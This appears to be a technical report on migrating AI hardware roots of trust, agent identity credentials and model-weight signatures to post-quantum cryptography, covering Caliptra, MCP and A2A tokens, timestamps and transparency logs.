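Caliptra's specification lists what a manufacturer or owner can still change once a chip has left the factory. Its list of fuses is out of date in places, but the general arrangement is clear:

| Part of the chip | Can it change later? |
|---|---|
| ROM program, including the signature algorithms it can check | No |
| Hash of the manufacturer's key list | No |
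| Revocation of the manufacturer's keys | Yes, for up to 4 ECDSA keys and either 32 LMS or 4 ML-DSA keys |
| Hash of the owner's keys | Yes, the owner can set it in the field |
| Firmware version counter | Yes, but only upwards |

The manufacturer can retire keys from its list but can't add new ones. The spare ECDSA keys are useful if a key is stolen, but after a mathematical break they would gain the manufacturer only a little time. The firmware includes only their hashes, so an attacker can't start work on one until its public key appears in an update. If deriving a private key takes a few days, the attacker could soon work through all four. To prevent this, the chip must also require a post-quantum signature, and its ROM must already contain the code to check one.

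Attestation is easier to repair in one respect, because the trust anchor is in the laboratory's verifier, which the laboratory can update. But the chip must be able to sign with a new algorithm, and the manufacturer must find a trustworthy way to certify the new key. After a break, the manufacturer can't rely on the old key to certify the new one, because an attacker could use the old key to certify a key of their own.

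Certificate lifetimes offer little help. A Caliptra chip gets its first certificate at the factory and can't renew it, and the specification sets the expiry date at 31 December 9999. AMD is more flexible, since it creates a chip's certificate on request and the chip's key changes with its firmware version. A new algorithm might fit into that process, but the 2025 specification provides only for ECDSA.

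NSA's *The Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 and Quantum Computing FAQ* (2024) prioritizes firmware signatures over other uses because devices often keep the same firmware-signing algorithm for life. The agency advised manufacturers to start with LMS or XMSS instead of waiting for validated ML-DSA products. Quantum Computing Report gives hardware a lead time of five years. At that pace, an algorithm a chip designer chose in December 2026 would reach customers at the end of 2031, and older chips would still be in use.

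### How long the hardware stays in use

AI accelerators are among the shorter-lived devices that run models. In 2025, the largest cloud companies depreciated their servers over about five or six years. This is a rough guide to how long an accelerator stays in a leading data centre, although its owner may keep it longer for lighter work or sell it.

The average car on American roads is more than 12 years old, and hospitals often keep scanners for a decade or more. Espressif (2026), which makes inexpensive chips for connected devices, writes that products with its ESP32 chips often remain in use for 10 to 15 years. Ivezic estimated 15 to 30 years or more for industrial equipment.

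An accelerator bought in December 2026 and used for six years would leave service in 2032. A connected device bought at the same time might run until 2041, and an industrial controller until 2056. Going by the Global Risk Institute's survey, the accelerator will probably be out of service before a quantum computer can break its keys, but the other two may still be in use.

A data centre operator also has more ways to protect old hardware than the maker of a car or an infusion pump. The operator knows where its machines are, controls who can update them, and can remove a faulty model from service. The maker may not know who owns the device now. If the root of trust accepts only a broken algorithm, the maker may have to recall the device or replace a circuit board.

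Replacing hardware often doesn't help a laboratory that still accepts reports from old machines. Morgan Stern of the NSA gives the example of a network in which 99 per cent of devices have moved to post-quantum algorithms. About 98 per cent of the connections between devices are safe from eavesdropping, since 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 0.98, but an attacker can still use one of the remaining weak identities to pose as any device on the network. Similarly, a laboratory that accepts ML-DSA reports from new chips and ECDSA reports from old ones is still exposed, because a forger can claim to have an old chip. The laboratory has to reject ECDSA reports, even from genuine machines, or limit what it sends to the machines that use them.

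### Post-quantum designs

Several replacements already exist, though few AI systems are known to use them:

| Design | Signatures for starting up | Signatures for attestation | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caliptra 2.1 | ECDSA P-384 with LMS or ML-DSA-87 | ECDSA P-384 with ML-DSA-87 | Introduced October 2025 |
| OpenTitan, first generation | SLH-DSA | No post-quantum signature announced | In Chromebooks since March 2026 |
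| OpenTitan, second generation | ML-DSA | ML-DSA | In development in March 2026 |
| TPM 2.0, version 1.85 | Not its main job | ML-DSA | Specification announced March 2026 |

Caliptra matters most for AI accelerators because it goes inside the processor. Microsoft, AMD, Google and NVIDIA founded the project in 2022, according to *Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025), a post on Microsoft's Azure blog. Bryankel reports broad adoption but doesn't list the products, and NVIDIA's founding role doesn't show that its current GPUs contain the post-quantum version. Size is not much of an obstacle, since the CHIPS Alliance expects the core to take up less than a square millimetre of a large chip.

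The choice between LMS and ML-DSA affects the manufacturer more than the chip, because the manufacturer has to keep track of LMS's one-time keys while the chip only checks signatures. Caliptra allows the manufacturer 32 separate LMS trees with 2¹⁵ signatures each, or about a million in total. The specification recommends creating the trees in signing devices in different places, so that if one device fails, the manufacturer can switch to another tree that its chips already accept, without copying any private key.

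For attestation, the specification calls for both an ECDSA and an ML-DSA signature on every certificate, but its detailed certificate tables still list only ECDSA. A buyer should therefore ask which signatures a particular chip produces and which the verifier requires.

OpenTitan is a separate open-source security chip that Google developed with partners. *Post-Quantum Secure Boot on OpenTitan* (2024) describes samples that came back from the factory earlier that year with SLH-DSA signature verification in their ROM. The designers had to commit to the algorithm before NIST published the final standard in August. Fabrication of the production chips had begun by February 2025, according to Google's *Fabrication begins for production OpenTitan silicon* (2025).

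The first products took another year. Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) announced that Chromebooks with the chip were on sale and that Google expected to start using it in its own data centres later that year. That would protect some of the company's servers, but it wouldn't show how Google signs the firmware of its TPUs. The first generation's post-quantum check uses SLH-DSA, which the NSA's 2024 guidance doesn't allow in national security systems. The planned second generation supports ML-DSA, which the NSA does allow.

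Most business computers also contain a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a component that stores keys and signs measurements of the startup process. According to Trusted Computing Group's *New spec implements PQC measures to mitigate quantum attacks* (2026), version 1.85 of the TPM specification adds ML-DSA for attestation keys and ML-KEM for the keys that identify a TPM.

Existing TPMs don't gain these algorithms automatically. The Trusted Computing Group's *Is your TPM truly PQC ready?* (2026) calls a TPM "PQC-ready" if it meets the new requirements and "PQC-upgradable" if its maker can bring it up to them in the field. The upgrade must be quantum-safe, because if the TPM relied on an RSA signature to authenticate it, an attacker who had broken RSA could install a forged upgrade first. In August 2026 the group was still preparing its certification programme for PQC-ready TPMs, so buyers had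 to rely on manufacturers' claims. The group also warned that a PQC-ready TPM doesn't make the rest of the computer ready.

Another part is UEFI Secure Boot, the stage between the firmware and the operating system that PKfail affected. The UEFI Forum (2026), the industry body behind it, presented a post-quantum plan in April. Secure Boot keeps one list of software the computer may start and another of software it must block, and it checks signatures on changes to both. These signatures and those on the startup programs all have to move to new algorithms. If only the startup programs had post-quantum signatures, an attacker could forge a change that adds his own software to the permitted list.

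### Keys taken from working chips

In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University reported that they had used physical access to Intel server processors to obtain attestation keys that the hardware is designed to protect. With these keys, they could sign false reports that passed verification, without having to break ECDSA.

Chip makers often exclude attacks that require physical access from the threats their products are meant to resist. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* does so for another academic attack, which targeted the company's security processor, but AMD still released fixes for several server lines in December 2025. Physical access is a bigger concern for a laboratory that rents machines than for one that owns its data centre, because the provider's staff can reach the hardware. Confidential computing is supposed to protect customers from those staff.

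Attackers don't always need physical access. In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed a flaw that let a malicious cloud operator forge AMD attestation reports using only software, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*.

ML-DSA would not have prevented any of this, but the damage from one stolen chip key is easier to contain than that from a derived root key. If the manufacturer learns of the theft, it can revoke the stolen key without affecting other chips. A laboratory can also accept reports only from machines whose locations and operators it has checked, so a key stolen from any other chip is useless against it.

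## Agent identities and signed credentials

Attestation lets a laboratory check a machine that somebody else controls. Companies similarly need to check which AI agent is contacting them and for whom it acts. Suppose the hospital has an agent that reorders medicines from a wholesaler. Before accepting an order, the wholesaler's server must check that the request comes from the hospital's agent and that someone at the hospital has allowed the agent to make purchases.

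### One request from start to finish

Many agents reach outside tools and data through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface that Anthropic introduced in 2024. Under the rules in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), an order could go like this:

1. The agent sends its request without any credentials. The wholesaler's server refuses, and tells the agent where to find the authorisation server, or issuer, which hands out credentials.
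2. The agent's software identifies itself to the issuer, preferably with a web address that leads to a description of the software.
3. The software makes up a random secret and sends the issuer its hash. A pharmacist logs in through a browser and approves the agent's access, and the issuer returns a one-time code.
4. The software sends the issuer the code and the secret. If the secret matches the hash, the issuer returns an access token. Someone who had intercepted only the code could not get this far.
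5. The agent repeats its request with the token attached, and attaches the token to every later request too.
6. The server checks that the token is genuine, that it hasn't expired and that the issuer made it for this server. If the token permits ordering, the server accepts the order.

These steps come from OAuth, which websites already use to let one program act on behalf of another program's user. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that the secret in steps 3 and 4 protects the exchange but doesn't authenticate the agent. An MCP extension lets agents hold their own credentials.

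The access token is often a JSON Web Token (JWT), which consists of three blocks of text separated by dots. The first block names the signature algorithm. The second lists who issued the token, who the agent acts for, which server should accept the token, what it permits and when it expires. The third is the issuer's signature on the other two. The server checks the signature with the issuer's public key, which the issuer usually publishes on the web.

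MCP doesn't require this format. The sample token in its specification uses HS256, a hash computed with a secret that the issuer and the server share. HS256 has no public key from which an attacker could derive the secret, and a quantum computer would help little. But anyone who can check such a token can also make one, so a shared secret suits a single company better than an issuer whose tokens many companies accept.

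### What each system signs

MCP connects agents to tools, while the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google introduced in 2025, connects agents to each other. Each agent publishes a card with its name, its skills, its web address and the credentials it requires. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes an attack called shadowing, in which an attacker copies a trusted card and changes only the address, so that work goes to the attacker instead. A signature on the card would expose the change.

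The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* makes signatures on agent cards optional and only recommends that clients check them. The card can also include a link to the public key. Following that link gives a client little assurance that the card is real, because an attacker could sign a false card with his own key and link to that key. The client needs a separate reason to trust the key, such as a list of known providers.

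SPIFFE is an older standard that gives identities to running programs, including agents. Its issuer checks properties of the process, then gives it a short-lived certificate or JWT. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) points out that this authenticates the program but doesn't establish what it will do next.

A verifiable credential is a signed statement that its holder keeps and shows when needed, like a digital diploma. IETF's draft *Agent-SD-JWT* (2026) would put agent cards into a credential that reveals only selected facts. The issuer signs hashes of the facts, the agent discloses the facts a service needs, and the service hashes them and compares the results with the signed hashes.

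| System | Signature algorithms | Lifetime | Optional? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2A agent cards | ECDSA on P-256 and RSA given as examples | No expiry date on the card | Yes |
| MCP access tokens | The issuer decides | The issuer decides | Yes, all of MCP's authorisation is optional |
| OpenID Connect, the login system built on OAuth | RSA or elliptic curves | Often about an hour | Signing is normal for login tokens |
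| SPIFFE | ECDSA on P-256 by default in SPIRE, the main implementation | By default, an hour for certificates and five minutes for tokens | A company chooses whether to use SPIFFE |
| Verifiable credentials | ECDSA or EdDSA in the W3C's standard schemes | The issuer decides; can be years | For agents, mostly proposals so far |

Issuers also have to replace their own signing keys. SPIRE does so every 24 hours by default. A2A forbids clients to use expired or revoked keys but doesn't set a lifetime for them, and MCP's rules don't cover how the issuer works. Few figures exist on how often issuers replace their keys in practice, but the key that Storm-0558 used to forge Microsoft login tokens in 2023 was seven years old.

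Many agents have no signed identity. Otsuka and colleagues cite a survey in which only 21.9 per cent of organisations treated agents as having their own identities, while 45.6 per cent used shared API keys. An API key is a secret string that a program sends with each request, like a password. There seems to be no public count of how many A2A cards are signed or how many clients check the signatures.

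### Acting for somebody else

The hospital's agent might pass part of its work to a second agent, which passes part of that to a third. OAuth handles the first step well, but Otsuka and colleagues found no widely deployed standard for verifying the whole chain. So the wholesaler may not be able to tell whether a person ever approved the order it receives from the third agent.

Several proposals would close this gap with more signatures. In *HDP* (2026), a token records what a person authorised, and each agent in the chain adds a signed entry. The recipient can check the chain offline, using only the issuer's Ed25519 public key and the current session number. In the Agent Payments Protocol, the user signs a mandate that the agent shows to a payment service. *Law at the Speed of AI* calls this protocol the exception among current approaches because it takes steps towards a chain of authority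 leading back to a human.

### What an attacker could do with an issuer's key

An attacker who can break the algorithm that signs access tokens could derive the issuer's private key from its published public key. He could then sign new tokens with today's date, in the name of any user and with any permissions the issuer can grant. Tokens that have already expired would still be useless to him.

Some of MCP's safeguards would not stop an attacker who can forge tokens. Model Context Protocol (2026) requires each server to accept only tokens made for it, so a token stolen from one server won't work at another, but a forger can name any server in the token. Short lifetimes don't stop the forger either, because he can make a new token whenever one expires.

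Frequently replacing the issuer's key does help if deriving a key is slow. Suppose an attacker needs time *d* to derive a key and verifiers accept the key for time *r* after it appears. If he starts at once, he can use the key for *r* − *d*, or not at all if *d* is longer than *r*. The table compares a derivation time of three days, in line with the trapped-atom design for P-256, with one of ten minutes, closer to Google's. The key lifetimes are illustrative.

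| Key | Verifiers accept it for | Usable if deriving it takes 3 days | Usable if deriving it takes 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent's own key | 1 hour | Never | 50 minutes |
| Issuer's key, replaced daily | 24 hours | Never | Nearly 24 hours |
| Issuer's key, replaced quarterly | 90 days | 87 days | Nearly 90 days |
| Trust anchor | 10 years | Nearly 10 years | Nearly 10 years |

Replacing issuer keys daily would defeat the slower machine but do little against the faster one. It also depends on longer-lived keys. A verifier accepts the issuer's new key because a longer-lived key certifies it or because it came over TLS from the issuer's website. An attacker who derives the certifying key can supply a false issuer key, as can one who derives a web certificate authority's key and intercepts the verifier's connection. The main exposure is therefore in the trust anchors and in issuer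 keys that stay in use for months.

A server's one defence that doesn't rely on the signature is to ask the issuer whether it issued a token, since the issuer would find no record of a forged one. This requires an extra exchange of messages, and an attacker who can impersonate the issuer could give a false answer. HDP deliberately avoids such lookups so that agents can verify tokens offline, which means its check would not detect a token made with a derived key.

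### Credentials that outlast an hour

Most tokens are at risk only from the day of the break, because earlier ones will have expired, but some credentials last much longer. The Agentic AI Foundation, which oversees MCP, notes that agents' tasks may run for extended periods, and MCP's latest rules cover how software can request refresh tokens. Refresh tokens can remain valid for weeks or months, and they let software obtain new access tokens without asking the user again.

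Refresh tokens and API keys are secrets, so an eavesdropper can benefit from recording them. If the hospital never changed its API key, someone who recorded it in encrypted traffic could decrypt it after a break and use it without forging a signature. Post-quantum encryption and replacing the key both protect against this.

Signed payment mandates are vulnerable to backdated forgeries because they may be needed as evidence long after the payment. If a hospital disputed a 2028 order after ECDSA was broken, the wholesaler's signed mandate would not settle the dispute unless it had a trusted timestamp made with an algorithm that was still secure.

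### Why migration is easier than for weights

An access token is needed for a few hours at most, whereas a hospital may keep a model and its signature for ten years. A token issuer that changes algorithms therefore leaves no archive of old signatures that verifiers must keep accepting. The servers that check tokens are also online, and many already fetch the issuer's current keys automatically.

They can't fetch support for a new algorithm in the same way. Ghumare's example A2A client accepts only ECDSA on P-256, so its developer would have to change the program before it accepted anything else. New software also arrives at different times: the JavaScript toolkit for A2A reached version 1.0 in July 2026, four months after the specification. An issuer with thousands of customers would have to wait for the slowest to update or cut them off.

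A2A lets a card carry several signatures, so a card could be signed with both an old and a new algorithm. But it recommends only that clients verify "at least one signature", so any client that still accepted ECDSA would accept a card with just a forged ECDSA signature.

Some new designs make changing signature algorithms harder than necessary. In one mode of *AIP* (2026), an identity protocol for MCP and A2A, an agent's name is its Ed25519 public key. Verifiers don't have to look up the key, but anyone who reads the name has what they need to attack the key, and the agent can't change algorithms without changing its name. This mode is meant for single-task agents, for which these drawbacks do little harm. It would be a poor choice for an agent on other companies' lists of approved suppliers.

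### The cost of larger signatures

A 3-kilobyte signature is negligible next to the size of a model's weights, but an agent may send one with its token thousands of times a day. The signature must also be encoded as text in a web token, which makes it a third longer. The table assumes that the rest of the token is 480 characters, including the dots.

| Algorithm | Signature as text (characters) | Whole token (characters) | Traffic for a million requests |
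|---|---|---|---|
| ECDSA P-256 | 86 | 566 | 0.6 GB |
| RSA-2048 | 342 | 822 | 0.8 GB |
| ML-DSA-44 | 3,227 | 3,707 | 3.7 GB |
| ML-DSA-65 | 4,412 | 4,892 | 4.9 GB |
| ML-DSA-87 | 6,170 | 6,650 | 6.7 GB |
| SLH-DSA-128s | 10,475 | 10,955 | 11 GB |

A signature from any of the three versions of ML-DSA fits under the common 8-kilobyte limit for request headers, though one from ML-DSA-87 leaves little room for anything else. Chains of delegation would exceed the limit sooner because they carry several signatures. Four ML-DSA-65 signatures take up more than 17,600 characters, compared with 344 for four Ed25519 signatures.

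Certificates are less of a burden in this respect because a program normally presents its certificate once per connection and can then send many requests. Still, *Merkle Tree Certificate Post-Quantum PKI for Kubernetes and Cloud-Native 5G/B5G Core* (2026) proposes a way to avoid the growth in systems that run many small programs. The issuer arranges certificates in a Merkle tree and signs only the root. If the verifier already has the signed root, each certificate in a batch of about a million would need 20 hashes (640 bytes) instead of a 3,309-byte ML-DSA-65 signature.

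### Post-quantum tokens

The standards for ML-DSA in tokens and certificates are now ready. Prorock and Steele (2026), in *ML-DSA for JSON Object Signing and Encryption (JOSE)*, specify how to use all three versions of ML-DSA in web tokens and in a more compact binary format. They cite an October 2025 IETF standard that covers certificates. A2A uses the same token-signing format, so developers could put ML-DSA signatures on agent cards without changing the protocol. Support is optional for web tokens, however, and Prorock and Steele warn that ML-DSA may not suit uses that need small keys or signatures.

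Hybrid tokens are less mature. *PQ/T Hybrid Composite Signatures for JOSE and COSE* (Prabel, Sun and colleagues, 2026) defines a single signature that combines ML-DSA with ECDSA or EdDSA, but it was still a draft in February.

Engineers have built post-quantum OAuth outside AI agents. *QORE* (2025) describes a mobile network core whose components present tokens signed with ML-DSA-65, each valid for 15 to 60 minutes. *Study of Post Quantum status of Widely Used Protocols* (2026) cites an earlier test of a complete login system with post-quantum algorithms. It lists performance at scale and coordination between organisations as the main obstacles.

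For agents, the most detailed measurements come from Avizheh, Mallick and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIQ*. Their system lets users limit which agents may talk to each other and how many messages they may exchange. It avoids a large signature on every message by using a hash chain:

1. The agent picks a secret *s₀* and hashes it repeatedly, so that *sᵢ* = *H*(*sᵢ₋₁*), up to *s₁₀* for a session of ten messages.
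2. The agent's owner signs *s₁₀* with a post-quantum signature, and the agent sends it to the other side.
3. With its first message the agent reveals *s₉*, with its second *s₈*, and so on. The recipient hashes each value and checks that it gives the previous one.

Nobody else can produce the next value without reversing the hash function, and after ten messages the chain runs out, which enforces the limit. Avizheh and colleagues compared MAGIQ with SAGA, an existing system based on elliptic curves:

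| Measurement | SAGA | MAGIQ |
|---|---|---|
| Data to set up a session | 2.12 KB | 88.65 KB |
| Data per request | 0.59 KB | 0.56 KB |
| Security overhead per task | 0.165 s | 0.176 s |

A session with ten requests therefore takes about 94 kilobytes instead of 8. The extra time is barely noticeable compared with the seconds a language model takes to respond. In the tests with two agents, MAGIQ accounted for about 0.5 to 2.1 per cent of the total task time. Creating keys for a user or an agent took about 36 seconds, but this only has to be done once.

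These results come from a laboratory machine, with network delays sampled from separate measurements. They also don't show what would happen if a company kept ordinary OAuth but switched its signatures to ML-DSA, since each request would then carry the full signature. MAGIQ uses XMSS, whose one-time keys the signer must never reuse. Operators routinely copy agents and restore them from backups, which can cause reuse, but Avizheh and colleagues assume that honest users protect their keys and keep their records intact.

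Other proposals offer less evidence. According to *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026), a post-quantum delegation protocol called AITH can withdraw an agent's permissions within a second, and software has verified its five security theorems. The proofs assume the cryptography is unbreakable, so they verify the protocol's logic but not its signature algorithm. *AESP* (2026), a payment protocol for agents, includes ML-DSA-44 as an option. HDP and AIP, which appeared the same spring, rely on Ed25519, so developers are still building new agent identity systems on an algorithm they will have to replace.

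## Changing algorithms while old signatures remain in use

Signed models, unlike short-lived tokens, can remain in use long after a laboratory stops signing with ECDSA. A hospital may still be running one when somebody breaks ECDSA. A forger could then backdate a signature, so the hospital needs separate evidence of when the laboratory signed its model.

### Timestamps and logs as evidence of age

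The simplest evidence of when a signature was made is a trusted timestamp. The laboratory sends a hash of its signature file to a timestamping service, which adds the date and signs the two together. *Enabling the Long-Term Archival of Signed Documents through Time Stamping* explains that a thief can sign any document with a stolen key but, if the service is honest, can't get a timestamp earlier than the one on the owner's notice of a key change. The same is true of someone who derives the key mathematically, provided they can't also derive the service's key.

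The timestamping service must sign with an algorithm that the break doesn't affect, and the laboratory must get the timestamp before the break. An ECDSA signature from 2026 with an SLH-DSA timestamp from 2027 would remain usable if ECDSA were broken in 2031. If somebody had secretly broken ECDSA in 2026, the signature could be a forgery despite the timestamp, which would show only that the signature existed by 2027.

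As of December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI are keeping secret the dates when they discovered their cryptographic weaknesses. If those weaknesses affect signatures, outsiders can't tell which date separates safe signatures from doubtful ones. Laboratories can at least keep the doubtful period short by timestamping their older signatures soon.

A transparency log can provide the same kind of evidence for many signatures at once. Suppose the hospital knows that the log's root hash was *R* at the end of 2026, when the log had a billion entries. In 2036, about thirty hashes are enough to connect the laboratory's entry to *R*. A forger would have to find a second preimage for SHA-256 to connect a false entry to *R*, even with every private key the log ever used.

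The hospital still needs a reliable way to know *R*. After a break, it can't rely on the log's own signature on *R*, because a forger can sign a false root. Many logs also have witnesses, independent organisations that check that the log only grows and countersign its roots. This makes it harder for a dishonest operator to show different people different logs. But Hayden-IO, in *Dual-sign checkpoint with PQC signing algorithm*, a proposal to the Sigstore project, points out that an attacker could also forge the signatures of witnesses that use a broken algorithm.

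Saved copies of *R* don't have this weakness. If the laboratory, an auditor and another hospital each saved *R* in 2026, a forger would have to alter all three records. For this reason, the timestamping company Surety began printing a hash in *The New York Times* every week in 1995. Somebody also has to keep the log's entries, because they are needed to compute the path from an entry to the root. The hashes fix only the order of the entries, so the dates still depend on a trustworthy clock.

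According to Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA*, the project periodically starts a new log and freezes the old one, which makes copying easier. A frozen log has one final root, so 32 bytes are enough to protect every entry in it against later changes.

Hayden-IO proposes signing each new root of Sigstore's log with both Ed25519 and ML-DSA-65, which adds little work because one signature on a root covers every entry beneath it. Once an attack became known, Sigstore would pick a position in the log after which verifiers would trust only post-quantum signatures on files, while earlier entries would stay valid. The cut-off would come too late if the attacker kept the break secret for a year.

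This evidence helps only if the verifier checks it. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-54787* (2026) describes a flaw in Sigstore's Go library, which failed to compare the signing time with the validity period of some long-lived keys. Someone with an expired key could therefore make new signatures that the library accepted. Version 1.2.1 fixed the flaw, which was rated low severity.

### Renewing the evidence

Timestamps are signatures too, so they can also become insecure over time. *MoPS* (2017), a design for long-term storage, gets a new attestation that covers the old one before the old one stops being secure. *Evidence Record Syntax (ERS)* (Gondrom, Brandner and Pordesch, 2007), published as RFC 4998, is the internet standard for doing this and provides for two kinds of renewal.

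An archive renews a timestamp when the timestamp's signature algorithm is weakening or its certificate is about to expire. The archive hashes the old timestamp and gets a new timestamp on that hash. It doesn't have to read the archived files, so renewal takes no longer for a two-terabyte model than for a small file.

Hash-tree renewal is for when the hash function is weakening. A new timestamp on the old one would not be enough, because an attacker might swap the file for another with the same hash. The archive has to read every file again. Write *d* for the file, *E* for all the earlier evidence and *H′* for a new hash function. Slightly simplified, the archive computes

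*h* = *H′*(*H′*(*d*), *H′*(*E*))

and gets a timestamp on *h*. For Llama-3.1-405B this would mean about half an hour of hashing, if the new function is as fast as SHA-256.

Under both methods, one timestamp can cover thousands of files because the archive arranges their hashes in a Merkle tree and timestamps only the root. A verifier checks that each older timestamp was valid when the archive obtained the next one, and that the newest is still valid.

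The chain fails if an algorithm had already been secretly broken when a renewal was made. Gondrom and colleagues note that a broken algorithm affects every timestamping service that uses it, whereas a stolen key affects only one. To guard against such a break, they recommend keeping at least two separate evidence records, with different hash functions and with timestamps from services that use different signature algorithms. For a model, one service could use ML-DSA and the other SLH-DSA.

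Bouncy Castle, a widely used cryptographic library, supports both kinds of renewal, as documented in *Class ERSEvidenceRecord*. The record can be a separate file, so a hospital could keep one next to `model.sig` without changing the OMS format.

Renewing signatures takes little storage. *ELSA* (2018) considers a doctor's office that keeps patient records for 100 years, renews the signatures every two years and switches from RSA to XMSS by 2030. On that schedule, a model used for ten years would need about five renewals, which would add only about 250 kilobytes even with the largest SLH-DSA signatures.

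### Signing old models again

If the laboratory still exists, it can sign its old models again with a new algorithm. It doesn't have to hash the weights again if it has kept a reliable record of their hashes and SHA-256 is still secure.

*Post-Quantum-Resilient Audit Evidence for Long-Lived Regulated Systems* (2025) estimates that one processor core can make about 5,000 ML-DSA-65 signatures a second. Re-signing ten million records would take about 34 minutes on one core, or under 3 minutes on 16. At that rate, one core could sign statements for all two million models on Hugging Face in less than seven minutes. But Hugging Face can't sign in the publishers' names, so each publisher would have to sign for its own models, and some will have closed down or lost interest.

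The study recommends signing recent, high-risk records individually and protecting older archives with a signature on a Merkle root. A laboratory could do the same, starting with the models that hospitals and other critical users still run.

A laboratory re-signing its old models must not download them from a hub and sign them unchecked, because if someone had replaced a file, the altered version would get a genuine new signature. The laboratory should first compare each file with hashes it recorded before the break. A new signature also does not show when the laboratory first released the model, so a hospital that has to prove which model it was running in 2028 still needs a timestamp.

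Signing the original again doesn't help people who run quantised copies. Spoczynski and Melara note that every change to a model requires new hashing and a new signature. If whoever quantised the model has disappeared, somebody else might be able to rebuild the file from the original weights and sign the result. For one repository, *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* started from the developer's own weights and reproduced both the 16-bit version and quantised files made from it, bit for bit, but few publishers disclose enough for others to do this.

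### A 2026 model in 2036

Suppose the laboratory published a model in March 2026 and signed it with ECDSA through Sigstore. The later dates are invented. In 2027 the hospital gets an SLH-DSA timestamp on `model.sig`. In 2031 somebody breaks ECDSA. In 2032 the timestamp's certificate is about to expire, so the hospital gets a new timestamp that covers the old one.

In 2036 the hospital moves the model to a new server, whose verifier makes these checks:

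1. The 2032 timestamp is valid today. (If its certificate were about to expire, the hospital would have renewed it again.)
2. The 2032 timestamp covers the 2027 timestamp, which was still valid in 2032.
3. The 2027 timestamp covers `model.sig`, and ECDSA was still secure in 2027.
4. The ECDSA signature in `model.sig` is valid and belongs to the laboratory.
5. The hashes in `model.sig` match the files on the disk.

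A forger in 2033 could make a false `model.sig` that passes steps 4 and 5, and could also forge Sigstore's original log timestamp if it relied on ECDSA. But the forger can't get an SLH-DSA timestamp dated 2027, so the forgery fails at step 3 as long as the verifier requires that timestamp.

The hospital could avoid most of this work. If it pinned the model's hash before the break, it needs no signature for its own copy. If the laboratory signed the model again in 2027, the hospital can install the new signature and stop checking the old one. Renewed evidence is most useful for a model whose publisher no longer exists, or for convincing a court or regulator that has no reason to trust the hospital's own list of hashes.

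Owners can sometimes improve the evidence for old signatures without involving the original signer. *CPython Sigstore bundles migrated to include checkpoints* describes a script the Python Software Foundation ran to add signed log roots to the signature files of past Python releases, without signing the releases again. The purpose was to meet a newer file format, not to prepare for a cryptographic break, but a laboratory could add post-quantum timestamps to its own archive in much the same way.

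### The order of a migration

*Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (Barker, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives NIST's advice on changing cryptographic algorithms. It defines crypto-agility as the ability to replace algorithms in software, hardware and infrastructure while keeping systems secure and running. NIST published an updated version in June 2026.

Past algorithm changes have been slow. NIST standardised the AES cipher in 2001 but didn't disallow its predecessor, Triple DES, until 2024. The current change is larger because organisations have to replace every public-key algorithm they use.

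The work starts with an inventory. Barker and colleagues advise organisations to list where they use cryptography and rank the uses by how critical they are. An AI laboratory would need to list its signing keys, the programs and devices that check its signatures, the trust anchors they hold, and the outside services it relies on, such as logs and timestamping. Microsoft's forgotten licensing service shows the risk of leaving something off the list. Some entries can stay as they are. Dahme's scheme for protecting training data, for instance, uses ML-DSA-65 for signatures but still uses SHA-256 for its hash trees.

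Next, the laboratory has to deliver new trust anchors while the old ones are still secure, because verifiers normally use an old key to authenticate a new anchor.

The Update Framework (TUF), which Sigstore uses to distribute its trusted keys, keeps the current keys in a numbered root file. A verifier moves from version 7 to version 8 only if enough of the key holders in version 7 and enough of those in version 8 have signed the new file. Version 8 can therefore introduce post-quantum keys safely if the laboratory publishes it before the keys in version 7 become breakable. But a server switched off in 2026 and restarted in 2036 still trusts the 2026 keys, and would accept a forged version 8 if attackers could break those keys by then. Its owner should install the current root file by hand from a trusted source.

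Once verifiers hold the new anchors, the laboratory can sign each release with both algorithms. Barker and colleagues compare two ways of arranging the keys. The laboratory can put both keys in one certificate under a hybrid trust anchor, but this may require a second migration when it drops the old algorithm. Or it can run two separate chains, which gives verifiers two chains to check but lets the laboratory later stop issuing certificates under the old anchor. Separate chains look better for model weights because the extra check takes almost no time.

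Users then have to update their verifiers. Barker and colleagues want systems to show when their users have moved to a new algorithm. Secure email can do this because mail programs can signal which algorithms they accept. A laboratory usually can't see who checks its signatures, or with what software, so it will have to announce a date for the change and accept that some checks will fail.

Some verifiers can't change. For old systems with built-in cryptography, Barker and colleagues suggest a gateway that handles the cryptography for them. For example, a hospital could have a gateway check the new signature before passing a model to an old machine. This protects the machine only if it can't receive models any other way.

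### Refusing the old algorithm

Until this point, the migration has barely improved security. The models have post-quantum signatures, but an attacker can remove them and attach a forged ECDSA signature instead. The table shows which forgeries would get through under each rule:

| What the verifier requires | Attacker can forge only ECDSA | Attacker can forge only ML-DSA |
|---|---|---|
| ECDSA | Accepted | Rejected |
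| Either signature | Accepted | Accepted |
| Both signatures | Rejected | Rejected |
| ML-DSA | Rejected | Accepted |

A verifier that accepts either an ECDSA or an ML-DSA signature is only as strong as the weaker algorithm. Adding ML-DSA as an alternative therefore gives no protection against a break of ECDSA, and it gives attackers a second algorithm to try.

*The State of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Ristić, 2026) describes the same problem on the web. Someone who derived a certificate authority's old key could issue an elliptic-curve certificate for a site that already uses a post-quantum one, and browsers that still accepted elliptic curves would trust it. Ristić thinks moving the web could take decades unless a signal tells browsers which sites to trust only with post-quantum certificates.

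A hospital has an easier task than a browser, which has to deal with millions of sites. If the hospital gets models from ten publishers, it can set a rule for each and refuse a publisher's ECDSA signatures as soon as that publisher has switched to a new algorithm. It needs to learn of the switch through a channel where the attacker can't forge messages.

Organisations tend to put off this last step because refusing an algorithm breaks things that were working. Barker and colleagues write that administrators hesitate to disable old algorithms for fear of cutting somebody off. In 2006, NIST urged US agencies to stop relying on SHA-1 signatures by the end of 2010. Its current deadline for abandoning SHA-1 completely is the end of 2030.

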